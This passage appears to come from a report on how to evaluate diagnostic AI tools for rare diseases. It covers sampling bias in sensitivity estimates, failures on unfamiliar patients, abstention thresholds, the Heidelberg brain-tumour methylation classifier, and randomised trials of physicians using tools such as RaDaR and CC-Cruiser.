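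A published example may have a similar flaw. *PheIndex*, the algorithm in *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders*, flagged 1,088 of 93,154 newborns as possibly at higher risk of a genetic disorder. Researchers then reviewed charts and reported a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 97% and an accuracy of 94%. A specificity of 97% across all the births would have meant about 2,700 false flags, more than twice the number the algorithm raised in total. The three percentages therefore apply only to the reviewed charts, and they are consistent with each other only if between 30% and 55% of those children were affected.

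How the reviewers chose the unflagged charts matters more than the 90%. If they had drawn them at random from all the unflagged births, the same figures would imply a sensitivity of only about 10% to 20% across the whole population. If they had chosen them from children who were already ill, the sensitivity could be quite different.

MendelScan's sensitivities avoid this form of the bias because doctors made the diagnoses without the tool. But like the benchmarks of solved cases, they leave out undiagnosed patients, for whom the true sensitivity could be even lower than 3.8%. In the Boston study, 358 cases remained unsolved, and nobody knows how many of them had an answer in the data that the model missed.

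The direct remedy is to test a random sample of unflagged people. If a is the number of flagged people with the disease, U the number of unflagged people and m the share of the sample who have it, then:

sensitivity = a / (a + U × m)

In the example, testing 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged children would find about three with a disease. The formula would then give a sensitivity of 28 / (28 + 300), or 9%, which is close to the truth. However, the exact interval for three in 1,000 is wide, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 3% to 31%. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include nobody with a disease that affects one person in a million. Sampling is therefore feasible for a tool like ThinkRare, which looks for any genetic disease, but not for an algorithm aimed at one ultra-rare disease.

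Hospitals can use tests more efficiently by sampling more heavily among people who came close to being flagged, then weighting the results to match the whole population. They can also follow unflagged patients for several years and count later diagnoses, although this misses anyone doctors never diagnose. A third option is to use research that sequences everyone in a group, regardless of symptoms or flags. Beggs said at the OpenAI event that his colleagues had helped run projects that sequence newborns, including every baby sick enough for intensive care. A developer could run a tool on those children's records, with the genetic results removed, and count the diagnoses it found and those it missed.

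## Failures on patients unlike those in the test set

Nearly all the tests described so far score a tool on patients whose disease is among its possible diagnoses, but clinics will also use it on other patients. An out-of-distribution case is a patient, image or disease unlike those developers used to build and test the tool. A good test score is weak evidence of how well the tool performs on such cases, because the test set included few or none.

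Test sets for rare diseases are so small that they can leave out even fairly common variations. If one patient in ten has a mild form of a disease, a random sample of five patients will include no mild cases 59% of the time, and a sample of 20 will include none 12% of the time.

### How a case can be unfamiliar

| What is unfamiliar | Example | What the tool is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or record format | A hospital's scanner produces darker images than those used in training | Make more errors on every disease |
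| Population | Most training photographs show people of European ancestry, and the patient has African ancestry | Miss signs in that group, or flag ordinary features |
| Form of the disease | An adult has a mild version of a disease that doctors know from severely ill infants | Name a commoner condition |
| Number of diseases | A child has two genetic disorders, each with its own signs | Name one of them, or a wrong disease that seems to explain both |
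| The disease itself | Doctors first described the disease after the developers had trained the tool | Name the most similar disease on its list |

Diagnostic models can perform much worse when the equipment or data format changes. This happened to the muscle-disease model on another institution's images and to RaDaR when it was given only phenotype terms.

Combinations of diseases are the hardest to cover because there are so many. The 404 diseases that account for 98% of South Africa's rare-disease patients form 81,406 possible pairs. A developer can test some of them by merging the signs of two real patients into one record, but two diseases in one body may interact in ways that a merged record doesn't show. Doctors also overlook second diagnoses, as researchers found in one of the cases they solved in the Boston study of unsolved genomes.

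### Forced choice and diagnostic scope

A tool with a fixed list of diseases calculates a raw score z for each one and converts the scores into percentages, usually with this formula:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

The percentages always add up to 100%, so none of the probability is left for diseases that aren't on the list. The percentages also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a tool lists three diseases, and a typical patient with disease A gets raw scores of 5, 1 and 0. The formula gives disease A 97.6%. Another patient has an unlisted disease that only faintly resembles A, and gets raw scores of 1, −3 and −4. Each score is four points lower, but the formula again gives disease A 97.6% because the differences are the same.

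A calibration check will not reveal this problem if every patient in it has a listed disease. Suppose a model passes such a check, but 30% of a clinic's patients have unlisted diseases, and the model reports 97.5% confidence as often for them as for other patients. Only about 68% of its answers at that confidence will be right.

A tool's diagnostic scope is the set of diseases it can name, and it cannot correctly diagnose a patient whose disease is outside that scope. The version of the facial-analysis software GestaltMatcher used in *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2 cause a recessive neurodevelopmental syndrome* (2026) was trained on photographs of people with 274 disorders. That is about 4% of Orphanet's list, although many rare diseases do not affect the face. At the rate of 123 new diseases a year, a tool whose list was fixed three years ago lacks about 370 diseases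 that Orphanet has since added.

Large language models have no fixed list of diseases and can name any that appears in their training text. Their scope is much wider, but developers have to find its limits by testing.

### Holding out hospitals and diseases

Developers can test a tool on unfamiliar cases by leaving some of their own data out of training. With data from eight hospitals, for example, they can hold out one hospital, train the tool on the other seven, test it on the one held out, and repeat this for each hospital. Each patient then serves as a test case once, for a version of the tool trained without data from that patient's hospital. If ordinary cross-validation gives 24 correct answers out of 30 and holding out hospitals gives 18, developers can estimate that the tool will get six fewer answers right out of 30 at a new hospital. The real drop may be larger, because hospitals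 that share data in one project tend to be similar.

All the patients with a rare disease may come from a single specialist centre. A model can then learn to recognise that centre's scanner instead of the disease, which will raise its score in ordinary cross-validation. Holding out that centre to test for this would leave no cases of the disease in the training data. A partial check is to run the model on the same centre's patients who have other conditions and see whether it diagnoses them with the disease too.

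Holding out diseases works in a similar way. Developers remove every patient with a given disease from training, then test the tool on those patients and count how often it confidently names another disease. This suits rare diseases well because the cases can be pooled across diseases. With 100 diseases and five patients each, a developer who holds out ten diseases at a time has 500 test cases after ten rounds, each from a disease that was absent from the tool's training. That is enough to estimate the rate of confident errors to within a few percentage points.

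The result of a held-out disease test depends on which diseases the developers remove. If they hold out one subtype and leave its close relatives in, the tool will often name a relative, which a doctor might still find useful. If they hold out a disease unlike any other on the list, the tool may refuse to give a diagnosis more easily. Undiscovered diseases may be harder for the tool than held-out ones, since a disease that looks very different from all others is more likely to have been noticed already.

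Holding out a disease can also test whether a tool groups its patients together without having learned to. The RNU4-2 study did this with ReNU syndrome, a developmental disorder caused by a harmful variant in one copy of the gene RNU4-2. To find out whether 11 people with variants in both copies resembled people with ReNU syndrome, the researchers kept ReNU patients out of GestaltMatcher's training. They then measured how similar the software found the faces within three groups: 90 people with ReNU syndrome, those 11 people, and 100 people with 100 different disorders. If the software had trained on ReNU faces, it would have learned to place them close together, and any similarity would have come partly from the training. The 11 people form 55 pairs, but each person appears in ten of them, so the evidence still comes from only 11 people.

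### Small sets of dangerous cases

A hospital usually cannot retrain a tool it buys, but it can collect its own difficult cases. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this in five steps.

1. Decide exactly what the hospital will use the tool for.
2. List the kinds of case that are uncommon, risky or likely to confuse it.
3. Calculate how many images each kind needs.
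4. Collect the images and have an expert confirm the correct answers.
5. Run the tool, calculate its scores, and have a specialist look at each failure.

Researchers tried the method at Trillium Health Partners, a group of hospitals near Toronto, on a commercial tool that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones sooner. In the third step, they set the lowest sensitivity they would accept for each kind of case. If the tool's true sensitivity is 95%, as its developer reported, 68 abnormal images give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%. Showing that it is above 70% takes 19 images, and above 60% takes ten. A developer could therefore use the looser limits even for a disease with a few dozen patients.

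The finished set had 410 images. The 250 most recent X-rays served as an ordinary sample. The other 160 were 40 poor-quality images, 40 with critical findings, 20 with unusual findings, 20 with a single isolated finding, and 40 of collapsed lungs. Half of the collapsed-lung images were chosen to include a chest tube, because a model can learn to detect the tube, which is the treatment, instead of the collapsed lung.

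On the ordinary sample, the tool's sensitivity was 75.2%, compared with the 95.9% the developer had reported, and its specificity was 82.9% instead of 93.4%. It would have sent about one abnormal X-ray in four to the back of the queue, rather than the one in 24 implied by the developer's figure. On the critical, unusual and isolated findings, sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5%. Three other models, which the team had trained on public X-ray collections, showed similar weaknesses. All four missed an obvious case of pneumomediastinum, which is air in the middle of the chest and can be a surgical emergency.

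The models are old, so their scores do not show how well current X-ray tools perform, but the method still applies. For a group with 10 correct out of 20, the exact 95% confidence interval is 27% to 73%. Most groups also contained only abnormal images, so the test could not measure false alarms in them. Sanayei and colleagues say such a set should supplement a larger external validation and cannot replace it.

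The specialist's review is probably the most useful part for rare diseases, because a single failure can be informative. If a tool labels an obvious emergency as normal, a hospital learns that this can happen and can warn its doctors. A correct answer on the same image is much less informative, since a tool that recognises only half of such cases would also get it right half the time. Collecting the images takes modest effort. Six months of routine work would have supplied over 80% of them, and a year 96%, but the last 4%, which were the rarest kinds, needed three years of records.

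Decision-region analysis looks for weaknesses without any new patients. The analyst takes three images from the same group, for example three people with the disease, and blends them:

blend = a × image 1 + b × image 2 + c × image 3, where a + b + c = 1

Varying a, b and c produces hundreds of blends. The analyst counts how many of them the tool assigns to each diagnosis, then repeats this with other sets of three. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones in the test set. If it classifies 45% of the blends of sick patients as healthy, but only 5% of the blends of healthy people as sick, its default answer is "healthy", so its errors on unfamiliar patients will probably be missed diagnoses. In experiments with chest X-rays, classifiers had default answers that their ordinary scores had not revealed. On some tasks, including detecting covid-19, they gave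 those answers too often for patients from groups missing from the training data.

The analysis suggests which way a tool will err but not how often, and it cannot show which of two tools will perform better on patients unlike those in the test set. The blended images are also unrealistic. With five patients there are only ten possible sets of three, all drawn from the same five people.

### Abstention

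A diagnostic tool can abstain, meaning it gives no answer when a case is outside what it can assess. In the simplest form of abstention, the tool calculates a score for its best answer and shows the doctor that answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the doctor sees "no match".

Suppose a developer tests a tool on 200 patients, of whom 160 have a disease on its list and 40 do not. The table shows the results at four thresholds.

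| Threshold | Correct answers | Wrong answers, listed diseases | Wrong answers, unlisted diseases | Refusals | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 24 | 40 | 0 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 132 | 14 | 24 | 30 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 112 | 4 | 6 | 78 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 64 | 1 | 2 | 133 | 4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 28 wrong answers and loses 20 correct ones, which most doctors would accept. Raising it again to 0.99 avoids seven more wrong answers but loses 48 correct ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as a missing correct one. That might be true if the answer leads straight to surgery, but probably not if it only prompts a blood test.

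A developer has to include unfamiliar cases when setting the threshold. Without the 40 patients with unlisted diseases, this test would have shown 14 wrong answers out of 146 at a threshold of 0.5, or 10%. A developer aiming for 10% would have chosen that threshold, but the true figure in this clinic would have been 22%. The right threshold also depends on the share of unfamiliar patients, which is 20% in the example and would be higher in a clinic for people whom other doctors could not diagnose. The obvious way to get such cases is to hold out diseases from data the developer already has.

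Studies should also report a tool's refusals to answer separately for each disease. A tool can reach high accuracy by answering only the easy cases, which for most tools will be the more common diseases, so patients with the rarest diseases get "no match" every time.

Some blood tests look for patterns of chemical marks on DNA that are typical of certain developmental disorders. For these tests, *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Goel, Dudding-Byth and Kamien, 2026) advises laboratories to report a result as uninterpretable, not negative, if the patient's ancestry, age, tissue sample or other illnesses fall outside the range in which the test was validated. It also recommends that reports of borderline results give the threshold and the patient's distance from it.

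### The brain-tumour classifier

Pathologists already work with abstention when they classify brain tumours. There are more than a hundred types, many very rare, and pathologists examining the same tissue under a microscope often disagree. A tumour's DNA carries methylation, chemical marks that partly reflect the kind of cell the tumour grew from. *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier built from these marks at Heidelberg, which has since become part of routine diagnosis.

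The original version was trained on 2,801 samples in 91 classes, nine of which were normal or reactive tissue. It has 10,000 decision trees, each of which votes for a class. A second model converts the votes into a calibrated score between 0 and 1. If no class, or family of closely related classes, reaches 0.9, the report gives no match. The team required at least eight samples per class, so they left out several rare tumour types. Even if the classifier got all eight samples in a class right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 63%.

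Capper and colleagues then ran the classifier alongside ordinary diagnosis on 1,104 new tumours, with the pathologists unaware of its results.

| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match, and the pathologists agreed | 838 | 76% |
| Match, and the pathologists changed their diagnosis after re-examination | 129 | 12% |
| Match, and the disagreement remained | 10 | 1% |
| No match | 127 | 12% |

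If the ten unresolved disagreements were the classifier's only errors, 1% of its 977 answers were wrong. The true error rate is probably higher. The pathologists re-examined only the tumours on which they and the classifier had disagreed, so they would have missed any error they shared with it, and they knew the classifier's answer when they looked again. However, they also used other molecular tests in the re-examination, and five outside centres changed a similar share of their diagnoses (12% of 401).

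The classifier assigned no class to 127 tumours, many of which lay at the edge of the known classes or well away from them. Two came from young girls, resembled each other closely, and had extra copies of the same small stretch of chromosome 6, which includes the gene PLAGL1. The team suggested that they were a new type of tumour. A classifier without a threshold would have labelled both as some other type. The current classifier has a class for embryonal tumours with extra copies of genes from the same family as PLAGL1.

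Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, describe the current version, 12.8. It was trained on 7,495 samples and has 184 subclasses. That is about twice as many classes as before, but its cross-validated accuracy is still 95%. Several of the scientists own shares in the company that sells it. Some subclasses are still very small. Of the 27 subclasses of ependymoma, a tumour of the cells that line the brain's fluid-filled spaces, three have only seven or eight correctly classified samples in the cross-validation.

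The new version handles small classes by giving answers at four levels, from subclass up to superfamily, and it scores each larger group by adding the scores of its subclasses. If a tumour scores 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15 for three subclasses of one family, no subclass passes the threshold, but the family does with a score of 0.95. The pathologist gets a less specific answer instead of none, and for many subclasses the finer distinction does not yet affect treatment.

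Sill and colleagues still recommend a threshold of 0.9 because it performed well in cross-validation and is easy to explain. They also calculated the best threshold for each subclass, by maximising sensitivity plus specificity, and regard 0.9 as cautious because the highest of these was 0.77. But every tumour in these calculations belonged to a class that the classifier had learned. The results show that 0.9 separates known types of tumour from one another, but not how often an unknown type would score above it. The team could test this by removing one tumour family at a time from the training data, retraining the classifier, and counting how many of the removed tumours still get a match.

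The main comparison with the old version has a similar limitation. Sill and colleagues took 97,213 samples that version 12.8 had scored at 0.7 or higher, and found that the old version reached 0.7 on only 79,749 of them (82%). Version 12.8 was certain to reach 100%, because the comparison left out samples it scored below 0.7. The figures show that it classifies about 17,500 tumours that the old version could not, but not how many it leaves unclassified.

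Smaller studies give a better idea of how often the classifier leaves tumours unclassified. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool for Paediatric Central Nervous System Tumours* (2025) tested version 12.8 on 182 children's tumours in a middle-income country. The classifier labelled 19 samples as normal tissue, and 135 of the other 163 (83%) reached 0.9 for a family. The 17% that did not is no lower than the 12% of 2018, although the patients and hospitals were different. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (2022) used the old version with a threshold of 0.84. That threshold gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, according to *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* (2024). Of 240 tumours, 78% reached the threshold, 17% scored between 0.3 and 0.84, and 5%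 scored below 0.3, which laboratories generally treat as no match.

Rarer tumours were the most likely to go unclassified. In *Multiomic neuropathology improves diagnostic accuracy in pediatric neuro-oncology* (2023), a German study of more than 1,000 children, the old version of the classifier could not classify 20% of low-grade gliomas, the most common childhood brain tumours, or 37.6% of the tumours grouped as "other rare". The researchers plotted the unclassified tumours on a map of similar samples and could place another 229 by eye. They thought that 34 tumours, 3% of the total, belonged to types missing from the reference set.

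The threshold does not stop every confident error. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) tested the Heidelberg classifier and a US one on samples from 96 children, 11 of whom had a brain lesion that was not a tumour. Both classifiers matched some of these lesions to a tumour type with high confidence. Eleven lesions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but treating even one child for a tumour that isn't there would do serious harm, so a pathologist still has to look at the tissue.

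A classifier becomes harder to test once doctors trust it to make the diagnosis. *Outcome-associated factors in a molecularly defined cohort of central neurocytoma* (2025) ran version 12.8 on 136 samples thought to be central neurocytoma, a rare tumour that mostly affects young adults. The classifier confirmed 125 of them (92%), confidently put six in other classes, and gave five a score below 0.9. The researchers used these results to exclude misdiagnoses, which is reasonable for a study of survival. But if the classifier decides who has the disease, its sensitivity in the remaining group will be 100% whatever its faults. A test of the classifier would need to examine the 11 excluded patients. Some of the other samples were also in the original 2018 collection used to train the classifier.

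New classes will probably keep appearing, slowly. Based on 14 rare subclasses, Sill and colleagues estimate that finding ten more cases of one takes an average of 2.9 years when 1,236 tumours arrive each month. That is roughly one tumour in 4,300. They conclude that few clearly distinct types remain undiscovered, but say that poorer countries are under-represented in the data, so the conclusion is weaker for patients there. Because a tumour's classification can change when the list of classes changes, *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH-Mutant Gliomas* (2026) recommends that every report state which version produced the classification.

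### Faces and skin

Tools that analyse photographs of faces share human experts' problems with ancestry. Lesmann and colleagues note that upward-slanting eyelid openings are common in healthy Asian people, but a doctor elsewhere may take them as a sign of a syndrome. They also cite research in which European clinicians failed to recognise unusual facial features in people of African ancestry. Both errors can affect a photograph collection, because it contains the patients whom doctors recognised.

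Healthy faces differ between populations. *Fostering equity in precision health through diverse 3D facial data* (2026) cites a comparison of 206 healthy Chinese adults with 206 healthy white North Americans. The nose was narrower than a quarter of the face's width in 38.8% of the North Americans and 21.8% of the Chinese adults. A tool that treated a nose this narrow as a sign of disease would raise nearly twice as many false alarms among the North Americans. Real tools combine many features, so the effect on their answers could be larger or smaller.

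Developers can measure the gap by reporting accuracy separately for each ancestry, but a single rare disease has too few patients for a reliable comparison. Suppose a tool is right about 18 of 20 patients of European ancestry and 6 of 10 of African ancestry. The gap is 30 points, but by the standard exact test, a result at least this unlikely would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the tool were equally accurate for both groups. Comparing the groups within each disease and then combining the results across many diseases gives a clearer answer. It also keeps differences in which diseases each group has from looking like differences in accuracy. As of August 2026, Goel and colleagues still thought facial tools needed prospective validation across diverse populations. They advise caution with any patient outside the range of the training data, which for these tools depends on age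 and image quality as well as ancestry.

Skin-image tools can fail both because of a patient's ancestry and because they choose from a short list of diagnoses. The same rash can look red on pale skin and purple or brown on dark skin, and a tool that chooses among a few dozen common conditions has to label a rare inherited skin disease as one of them. If a tool lists 30 conditions and 3% of its patients have something else, its overall accuracy could be 90% even if it misdiagnosed all of that 3%. To check for these failures, a developer would leave whole conditions out of training, test the tool on them and on images of scars, tattoos and healthy skin, and count the confident errors separately for lighter and darker skin. If the threshold for declining to diagnose were set using only pale-skinned patients with the 30 listed conditions, the tool might decline to diagnose too many people with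 dark skin, or too few.

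## Comparisons and trials with physicians

The tests described so far score a tool by itself. In a clinic, a physician decides whether to follow the tool's suggestions, so an accurate tool can still fail to help if physicians dismiss its right answers or accept its wrong ones. Researchers can measure this in a randomised trial without needing many patients.

### Randomising physicians

A trial that randomises patients is hardly possible for a disease with 40 known patients, but researchers can randomise physicians instead. They collect a few dozen solved cases, cut each record off before the diagnosis, and ask every physician to diagnose some of them. A randomly chosen half of the physicians are allowed to use the tool. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in skill on average, so the difference between their scores estimates the tool's effect.

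The usual formula for the size of such a trial is:

physicians per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the physicians' scores, and Δ is the difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. The formula does not include the number of patients. The RaDaR team expected σ to be 24 percentage points and chose a Δ of 16, which gives about 35 physicians per group. The team recruited them through links on social media, and enrolment took five days in January 2026.

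The design estimates how much the tool changes physicians' answers on written cases. It leaves out examining the patient, choosing the tests and recording the findings, which someone else has already done. Physicians who join a study of rare diseases also look for one from the start, whereas in an ordinary clinic they may not think of one. If every case is a rare disease, the trial cannot count the patients without one whom the tool would send for needless tests.

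### The RaDaR trial

Chen and colleagues, the RaDaR team, randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 physicians finished. They worked in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology, and half had four years of experience or less. The 50 cases came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and each physician received five from their own specialty. The team randomised physicians in pairs matched by specialty and experience, and gave both members the same five cases so that neither group had easier ones.

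Each physician first diagnosed the cases unaided, then again with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, and accepted closely related diagnoses as well as exact ones.

| | Internet search alone | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct before any help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
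| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Helpfulness, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Accuracy was 21.4 percentage points higher with help (95% interval 11.2 to 31.7), a large effect for no extra time. The eight physicians who dropped out and were excluded from the analysis are unlikely to explain it. If each group began with 42 physicians, six of the eight were in the RaDaR group. Even if those six had scored zero and the other two had been right every time, average accuracy would be 42% with RaDaR and 31% without it.

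The randomised control group's accuracy rose by 16.5 points on a second attempt with a search engine, while the RaDaR group's rose by 36.1. Without this comparison, the full 36.1 points would have been attributed to RaDaR. Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1 without a control group. Junior, middle-ranking and senior clinicians diagnosed 110 rare-disease cases unaided, then reviewed the same cases two weeks later with the model's suggestions and reasoning. Any improvement therefore combines the effect of the model with the effect of seeing the case again.

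The RaDaR team barred the control group from using any large language model. The 21 points therefore measure RaDaR against a search engine, and a physician who already consults a general chatbot would probably gain less.

### Confident mistakes

After each case, the physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among wrong diagnoses, 65.9% had a rating of 4 or 5 in the RaDaR group, compared with 27.1% in the control group. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

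| | Internet search alone | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 200 | 180 |
| Correct | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, with low or middling confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |

RaDaR reduced the number of wrong answers but increased the number of confident wrong ones, from one answer in five to one in three. A physician who is unsure is likely to refer the patient or keep looking, but one who is confident in a wrong answer may stop, which can delay the diagnosis of a rare disease by years.

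High confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy, with or without RaDaR. Even if physicians had been highly confident in every correct answer, only about 60% of their high-confidence answers would have been right in either group. The main difference was that physicians using RaDaR were highly confident much more often.

The team also reports a higher "calibration error" with RaDaR (0.48 compared with 0.39), but this is weaker evidence. They calculated it as the average gap between a physician's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated physician, who is right with probability p and always states p as their confidence, has an expected gap of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.40 at 28% accuracy and 0.50 at 49%. The measure could therefore have risen by about as much as it did simply because accuracy moved closer to 50%.

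A second trial found that physicians' confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, in which Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues randomised 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway to work with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model that can legally be sold for medical use in the EU. The physicians' first choice was right in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. The correct diagnosis was among their three suggestions in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 without it.

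Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group had an average confidence of 39% and an accuracy of 22% before they saw the tool's output, and 57% and 33% afterwards. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 points to 24. Confidence also rose in the control group, which suggests that looking at a case again makes physicians more confident regardless of what help they have.

### Many physicians, few diseases

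The interval of 11 to 32 points in the RaDaR trial reflects the luck of which physicians took part. It mostly ignores the luck of which cases the team chose. A rough way to include both is:

SE² ≈ SE²(physicians) + τ²/m

SE is the standard error of the tool's average benefit, τ is the standard deviation of that benefit across cases, and m is the number of cases. The published interval implies an SE of about 5 points. Suppose τ is 40 points, because RaDaR helps a lot with some diseases and not at all with others. With 50 cases, the second term then adds a standard error of 5.7 points, and the interval widens to roughly 6 to 36. The sum is approximate because the published interval already reflects some of the variation between cases.

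Recruiting more physicians shrinks only the first term. With τ at 40 points, a trial with a million physicians and the same 50 cases would still have an interval 22 points wide. Even that interval is valid only if the 50 cases are a random sample of the patients physicians will see, but all 50 came from one specialist hospital. RaDaR's accuracy varied widely among its four test hospitals, so cases from another hospital could have given a noticeably different benefit.

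The trial's 50 cases cover at most 50 of the 6,527 diseases on Orphanet's list. On average, seven or eight physicians diagnosed each case, about half of them with RaDaR. Each disease in the trial was therefore tested with one patient and about four physicians per group, which is too few to draw conclusions about that disease.

ALLIANCE had this problem more severely because it used only three cases, all from published reports. The diseases were Cogan syndrome (inflammation of the eyes and inner ear), dermatomyositis (inflammation of the muscles and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever. The tool, Prof. Valmed, was right 33.3% of the time when working alone, about as often as physicians without it, so it could offer them little help on these cases. Replacing one case that it always solves with one that it never solves would lower its score by 33 percentage points. With three other diseases,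 the result might have been similar to RaDaR's.

### Software against specialists

Zhao and colleagues compared the diagnostic tool DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It listed the right disease among its first five suggestions in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI.

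DeepRare and the five specialists saw only a list of phenotype terms that software had extracted from outpatient notes. DeepRare was built for this format, whereas a specialist normally reads the full history, examines the patient and asks questions. RaDaR did much worse with phenotype terms than with full notes, and physicians may too. The comparison therefore shows that DeepRare is better than these five specialists at interpreting lists of terms, but not that it is better at diagnosing patients.

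The team also removed 37 of the original 200 cases because physicians judged that they had too little information. In a clinic, a doctor would ask such patients more questions or order another test, and a tool that always lists five diagnoses could mislead. The remaining cases were probably easier than usual, since DeepRare scored 64.4% on them and 58% on all 975 Xinhua cases.

On the second measure, the physicians had a small handicap because the team told them to list fewer than five diseases if they were very confident, while DeepRare always listed five. The study also has the opposite balance of cases and physicians from the RaDaR trial, with 163 cases but only five physicians, so their average can conceal one who did better than the software.

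Of these evaluations, only the one for RareLens included patients without a rare disease. Its developers, Chen and colleagues in Chengdu, used 371 rare-disease cases and 916 others, with 23 physicians from ten hospitals. The physicians recorded their own answer, saw the tool's, and could then revise theirs. The table shows the share of the 371 rare cases that were handled correctly through each stage.

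| Stage | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected a rare disease at the first visit | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Also named the right disease | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Also right on every later step, including treatment and prognosis | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The final row corresponds to about 3, 37 and 79 patients. The test is harsh because a physician who does not suspect a rare disease at the first visit automatically fails every later stage.

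Physicians with RareLens did much better than physicians alone but much worse than the software alone. When judging whether a disease was rare, they corrected 49.8% of their errors after seeing the tool's answer and changed 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The developers suggest that physicians distrust software that contradicts them, or stick to their first idea, but did not measure either. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two working alone.

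RareLens leads in the table partly because it suspects a rare disease so readily. The developers report that overall accuracy at the first stage was between 76.4% and 82.9% in all three conditions. Given the sensitivities above, RareLens must have wrongly flagged at least 15% of the people without a rare disease, and physicians alone at most 8%. On its developers' test set, the tool had wrongly flagged 6.5%. In a general clinic, where at least 19 patients in 20 have no rare disease, physicians who overruled some of its warnings could be helping their patients.

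### CC-Cruiser in the clinic

CC-Cruiser shows how much can change when a tool moves from selected images to a clinic. It detects congenital cataract, a rare clouding of the lens, from photographs of children's eyes. Its developers trained it on 410 images of eyes with cataracts and 476 of healthy eyes. In 2017 they reported that it matched individual ophthalmologists in several tests, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology told its readers that it was as accurate as ophthalmologists.

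From August 2017 to May 2018, researchers randomised 350 children at five Chinese eye clinics to a diagnosis from either CC-Cruiser or a senior consultant. A panel of cataract experts supplied the reference standard.

| | CC-Cruiser | Senior consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Correct decision on treatment | 70.8% | 96.7% |
| Minutes to a diagnosis | 2.8 | 8.5 |

Among 350 eyes in each group, CC-Cruiser misdiagnosed about 44 and the consultants about three. More than a quarter of CC-Cruiser's treatment decisions were wrong. Parents and children liked its speed, but saving six minutes would hardly justify an unnecessary operation.

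One likely reason for the drop is that all the training images came from a single hospital in Guangzhou. *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection* compares them with images that four other hospitals collected during the months of the trial. The children averaged 6.2 years old at those hospitals and 4.3 in the training set. The trial also took in children as they arrived, without a known diagnosis, and used each clinic's own photographs.

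The CC-Cruiser trial could randomise patients because congenital cataract is common for a rare disease and an expert can confirm it the same day by looking at the eye. The trial tested the software as a replacement for the consultant. If consultants had seen the software's answer before deciding, the trial might have found no harm, or it might have found that some consultants followed the software's mistakes.

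### Trials in routine care

There appear to be no randomised trials of the newer tools in rare-disease clinics. The closest recent study was prospective but not randomised. *Cracking the code* (Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 adults at the rare-disease centre of University Hospital Bonn who had been ill without a diagnosis for at least six months. Specialists from several departments discussed each patient in a case conference. The researchers then gave the same information to Isabel, a diagnostic program that predates large language models, and compared its suggestions with the specialists'. Nobody treating the patients saw Isabel's suggestions.

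For 66 of the 100 patients, none of Isabel's top ten suggestions matched any diagnosis from the conference. Isabel produced about 40 suggestions per patient and the conference two or three. Data-protection rules prevented the researchers from learning the final diagnoses, so they used the conference's opinions as the reference standard. The study therefore measured agreement, and where the lists differed, either could have been right. However, its patients were undiagnosed, and collections of solved cases leave such people out.

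The RaDaR team say a randomised trial in routine care could take years, because patients are scarce and diagnosis is slow. Scarcity is the smaller problem if the trial covers all rare diseases together. Suppose a tool raised the share of patients correctly diagnosed at an early visit from 28% to 49%, as in the RaDaR trial. A trial would need about 80 patients with a rare disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of people who see a doctor have a rare disease, researchers would have to enrol about 3,200 people in total.

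Researchers would then have to wait to find out who the 160 were, and some patients go years without a diagnosis. Sequencing everyone in the trial could shorten the wait, but it would miss diseases without a known genetic cause and give the control group a better chance of a diagnosis than routine care does.

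## What regulators accept as evidence for rare indications

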